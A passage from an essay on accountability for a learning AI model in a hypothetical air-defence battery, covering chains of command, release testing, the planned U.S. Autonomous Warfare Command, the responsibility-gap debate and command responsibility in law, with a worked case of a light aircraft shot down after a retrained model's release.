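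An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, suggests recording leaders' decisions and using them to refine the algorithms, so that mission command can work in teams of people and machines. Software might learn an army's habits this way, but it would also learn the bad ones, as the battery's model did from crews that fired at storks.

An updated model is hard to trust because it has no record yet, whereas a lieutenant who has led 100 good patrols is the same person on the next one. Armies also replace people overnight, and the U.S. Army tells commanders to assume a basic level of competence in units they have never worked with, because those units share its training. Shared training may not justify the same assumption about an updated model, since the stork model shared nearly all its training with the model before it.

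The one advantage of copying a model to twenty batteries is that it builds up a record twenty times faster than it would at one, because together they follow about 200,000 tracks a month. But copying also spreads the model's faults to every battery.

The remaining objection is that nobody can punish a machine. Punishment corrects the offender, makes others more careful and gives victims some justice. Retraining may correct a model better than a reprimand corrects a lieutenant. But fear of punishment can't make software careful, and a bereaved family would hardly see deleting a file as justice. A fair reply is that commanders already use guard dogs and missiles, which can't usefully be punished either, and remain responsible for them. But this reply treats the machine as equipment and the person using it as the subordinate.

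Comparing a system to a subordinate therefore helps commanders decide how much freedom to give it, but can mislead them about who should answer for it. In the invented corps, the most important subordinate is the officer who releases the model. Her superiors can ask her why she released it and replace her if she has no good answer.

### Authority down, information up

The fictional ministry gives the corps permission to use the system, and the corps gives each battery a narrower permission. The batteries should send information to the corps, which should pass it on to the ministry.

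| Who | May decide | Accepts the risk that | Must report upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Where the system operates, who approves shots, which test a model must pass | The system will sometimes lead to an attack on the wrong aircraft | Serious accidents, to the government and parliament |
| Corps | Which model to release, and to whom | A release has faults that its tests missed | Results for each type of object, and every withdrawal |
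| Battery commander | When to switch the system on, and whether to restrict it or restore the old model | Drones get through while it is restricted | Every restriction, blocked update or odd result |
| Crew member | Whether to fire | A track is not what it seemed on camera | Every shot, and every mark that looked wrong |

Under the U.S. Army manual, the higher commander should identify and reduce risks, including ethical ones, as far as possible instead of forcing unnecessary risk decisions on subordinates. A ministry that never states what error rate it will accept for piloted aircraft forces such a decision on a crew member who has three seconds to make it.

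Under a simple rule, anyone in the chain of command may narrow a limit, but only the level that set it, or a higher one, may widen it. The battery's commander could shrink her firing zone without asking, but couldn't extend it towards a village. The model couldn't change the zone at all. The corps needs to know when a battery narrows a limit, because a change such as a higher alert threshold lets more drones through. It would also want to know if twelve of its twenty batteries had restricted the same model within a day.

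Reports have to be condensed as they move up the chain of command, because twenty batteries raise about 11,800 alerts a month and nobody at the ministry could read them all. Reducing them to an average would hide the storks again. The ministry would do better to list events that must always be reported to it, such as a piloted aircraft marked as hostile, even when nobody fired.

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* treats differences in what each level knows as a pillar of mission command. The crew can see on camera that an object has wings, the corps can see a pattern across batteries, and the ministry may know of civilian flights. These differences are useful only if the relevant facts reach the person deciding, which takes time. Suppose the crew notices a fault on Tuesday, the battery reports it on Wednesday, the corps forwards it on Thursday and the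 ministry decides on Friday. If the ministry's order takes two days to come back down, the corps replaces the model on Monday morning.

If jamming cuts the battery off, the crew can keep fighting with the last approved model, but some permissions should expire. If the corps sends a list of friendly and civilian flights every morning, the list is out of date after a day, and the crew should then need a clear look at any track that might be a piloted aircraft before firing on it. A model that retrains itself should stop retraining until someone can check it again. Moltke's officers could depart from earlier orders when the situation demanded it, and the battery's commander might need to do the same to save the depot. The interceptor should stay within its limits even when she departs from her orders, because it can't explain its decisions afterwards as she can.

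Each level can also wrongly assume that another has checked. The crew assumes that the corps tested the model on everything that flies nearby, while the corps expects the crew to spot on camera whatever the tests missed. The ministry hears nothing about piloted aircraft and takes this as good news, while the corps takes passing the ministry's test as proof that a model is safe enough. Extra reviewers can make this worse. Suppose an officer who knows that she is the only check finds a fault 50 per cent of the time. If three officers rely on one another and each finds it only 15 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of them finds it is only 39 per cent. The corps could avoid this by assigning each serious danger, such as attacks on piloted aircraft, to one person and telling that person to assume that nobody else is checking for it.

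### Towards the centre or the edge?

AI may move authority up to headquarters or down to the fighting units. Officers have long complained about the "long screwdriver", a term for distant superiors adjusting small details of an operation with the help of satellites and live video. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes a prediction from the 1990s that mission command would end with the last company command that wasn't digital.

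Payne doubts that senior commanders have enough attention to meddle that much. The invented batteries raise about 400 alerts a day, which would take a general nearly seven hours to review at one minute each. Payne expects AI to move decisions down the chain of command, because a tactical system acts too fast for anyone above it to intervene and the links to headquarters are slow and open to attack. The machine may then do things that the commander's intent doesn't cover. Payne still opposes a ban because he thinks adversaries wouldn't cooperate and workable definitions would be hard to agree on.

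Payne seems right that authority moves to the edge at the moment of firing, but training moves it to the centre. Every Monday the corps changes how all twenty batteries judge a track, which is more influence than a general with a video feed had. Authority could therefore move in both directions at once, and the people most likely to lose it are those in between, such as the battery's commander, who neither trains the model nor has time to overrule it.

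### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The American plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, also centralises some work and distributes some across the services. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that the command, led by a four-star officer, would build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for the whole military. Ryan's *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* summarises the founding memo, under which the command would have its own personnel, budget, buying powers and career paths. Each service will also set up a component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

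The new command would have a lot of power for one headquarters, but it would support the regional commands, such as Central Command, which would continue to run wars. Hegseth also wants to move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders say that each theatre should build its own mix of systems, and that the military will choose which ones to buy in quantity based on competitions, exercises and combat performance.

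Combat performance is a good test of whether a drone flies under jamming but a poor one for rare errors, since a system could destroy hundreds of drones before it encountered its first light aircraft. The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is mostly about building affordable unmanned systems quickly and adapting them, and it doesn't specify who would release a retrained model. If the new command trained models and each theatre chose its own combination of them, the command and the theatre could each assume that the other had tested that combination.

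The command is still a plan. Vincent writes that a new unified command needs authorisation by law, but National Law Review says that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. Both agree that much of the plan would need action by Congress, because the Senate must confirm the commander and the special budget and buying powers may require legislation. Defense Daily calls support for the command in the defence bill tenuous. According to the November memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The Pentagon aims to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. A regional body with almost the same name already exists. U.S. Southern Command announced it in April in *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

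### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone in a chain of command could fairly answer for a machine that learns. Andreas Matthias made the argument about learning machines in general in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004):

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns in use follows rules that its makers didn't write and its operators may not know.
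3. So neither its makers nor its operators can fully predict or control what it will do.
4. So nobody is fairly responsible for some of its actions.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face this gap. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
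2. The programmers can't, if the weapon learns and chooses for itself, especially if they warned that it might attack the wrong targets.
3. The commander can't, because her orders don't determine which targets it chooses.
4. The machine can't, because it can't suffer a punishment.
5. So nobody can, and using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control everything they do but can't be held fully responsible for it. He had in mind machines with much more autonomy than the hypothetical battery.

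Many critics reply that the officer chose to use the weapon, and if she knew she couldn't predict what it would do, she can answer for taking the risk. An artillery officer can't say exactly where each shell will land, but she still answers for firing near a village. Sparrow considers this comparison and thinks it becomes unfair once the weapon really chooses its own targets.

For the battery, the critics have the better argument as long as someone has measured the risk. If the model marks one piloted aircraft in 1,000 as hostile and crews still fire on one in ten of those, the ministry has accepted an attack on about one flight in 10,000. If that attack happens and everyone took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the ministry is still responsible for accepting the risk. Wars already cause accidental deaths for which nobody is to blame, so Sparrow's opening premise also looks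 too strict. The critics' argument is weaker for a model that retrains itself every night, because nobody can say what risk they accepted. Matthias's argument fits that kind of learning best, since testers can at least examine a weekly release.

Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that developers and the chain of command share responsibility for autonomous weapons. This describes armies well, but each person's share could look too small to punish. Shares of blame don't have to add up to 100 per cent, however. For example, if two people push a car off a cliff together, each is fully responsible for it.

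The state can also pay compensation. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and, if it violates the rules, liable for compensation where the case demands it. A government can't escape responsibility by blaming its software. It can argue that there was no violation, because an honest mistake after reasonable precautions may be lawful. It can also pay without accepting blame, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to give $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. Compensation helps the families, but it doesn't meet Sparrow's demand that a person should answer for the deaths, and it will make officers more careful only if it has consequences for someone in the army.

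### Command responsibility in law

The law of war already makes commanders answer for some of what their subordinates do. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make commanders prevent breaches by their forces and, where necessary, suppress and report them. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach doesn't excuse a superior who failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it, despite knowing, or having information that should have enabled her to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen.

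The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, has a similar rule in Article 28. A military commander is criminally responsible if:

1. forces under her effective control committed a crime that the court can try;
2. this resulted from her failure to control them properly;
3. she knew, or should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it;
4. she didn't take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or refer it for investigation.

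Prosecutors must show that a civilian superior knew about the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. A court could therefore convict a colonel on evidence that wouldn't convict a minister, unless the minister was effectively acting as a military commander.

The law of command responsibility fits machines poorly because it covers a commander's failure to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, and a model can't commit a crime. The International Criminal Court tries only human beings, and most of the crimes it tries require intent and knowledge. If a model marks the wrong aircraft and the crew fires in an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. A known error rate of one in 1,000 also doesn't mean that a subordinate is "about to" commit a crime.

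Command responsibility still applies when people use the machine as a tool. If a battery's commander fired interceptors at a village and the colonel above ignored it, the colonel could be liable as the commander's superior. Someone who released a model knowing that it would attack medical helicopters might be directly guilty of a war crime, although lawyers disagree about how much recklessness is enough. National military law is more useful for ordinary carelessness, since many armies can punish officers for neglecting their duties without proving a war crime. A state could go further by requiring officers who release a learning system to take reasonable steps to find out how it behaves, and punishing those who fail to, even if nobody dies.

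### A civilian aircraft on Tuesday

Suppose the enemy facing the invented battery starts using a propeller drone with long, straight wings. The corps retrains its model and releases it on Monday. On Tuesday a light aircraft carrying a pilot and three surveyors flies towards the depot in haze at 60 metres per second. Its identification equipment is broken. The battery picks it up four kilometres away, and the model scores it 0.93. A crew member sees a dark, winged shape through the camera and fires after eight seconds, killing all four people.

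| Who | Knew | Could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Crew member | The score, the speed and a blurred shape | More, by looking for longer |
| Battery commander | A new model had arrived, and light aircraft use a nearby airfield | How the new model scores light aircraft, by asking the corps |
| Corps staff | The new model had marked 3 of 40 light aircraft as hostile in tests, and the old one none | Whether more trials gave the same result |
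| Developer | The original training data contained few light aircraft | Whether anyone had read its warning about this |
| Ministry | The model had passed the required test, which used averages | That averages can hide such faults, from the stork release |

The aircraft was still more than 3.5 kilometres from the depot and nearly a minute away, so the crew member had time for a longer look. It was also flying about twice as fast as the usual drones. But the battery's commander had taught her crews to decide within ten seconds, which makes sense for a small drone that appears close by. The crew member followed his training, and he had less information than anyone else. He would deserve much more blame if the camera had clearly shown a cockpit.

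The commander should have set a different drill for larger objects. After the storks, she also had good reason to suspect that a release could change what her console marked, although the notice for this one didn't mention light aircraft.

The corps staff had the most important evidence. The tester who signed the release might say that three errors could be chance, but this is plausible only when comparing the new model with the old one. If both were equally good, all three errors would come from the new one about one time in eight. If the new model really marked one light aircraft in 1,000, however, the chance of three or more errors in 40 would be about one in 100,000, so the staff should have known that the rate was far too high. They could have held the release back, limited it to batteries far from any airfield, or at least warned the crews.

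The developer met part of its duty by writing a warning. How much that counts in its favor depends on how prominent the warning was in the handbook and whether the corps had asked for help with retraining. The ministry's share of the responsibility depends on what the corps had told it. If the ministry had read a report about the storks and still kept a test based on averages, it should have known better. If the corps never sent a report, it was also at fault for that, and the ministry was at fault for not requiring one.

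The corps staff therefore bears most of the blame, and the ministry probably bears the next largest share. A court would be unlikely to convict anyone of a war crime on these facts, but the army could discipline the people who released the model. An inquiry might still blame only the crew member, because he fired. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

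If the battery's computer had instead retrained itself on Monday night, nobody would have tested the new version on 40 light aircraft or signed its release. The crew member and his commander would have known about as much as before, but the corps and the developer would have known nothing about that version. Most of the responsibility would then fall on whoever had allowed nightly learning.
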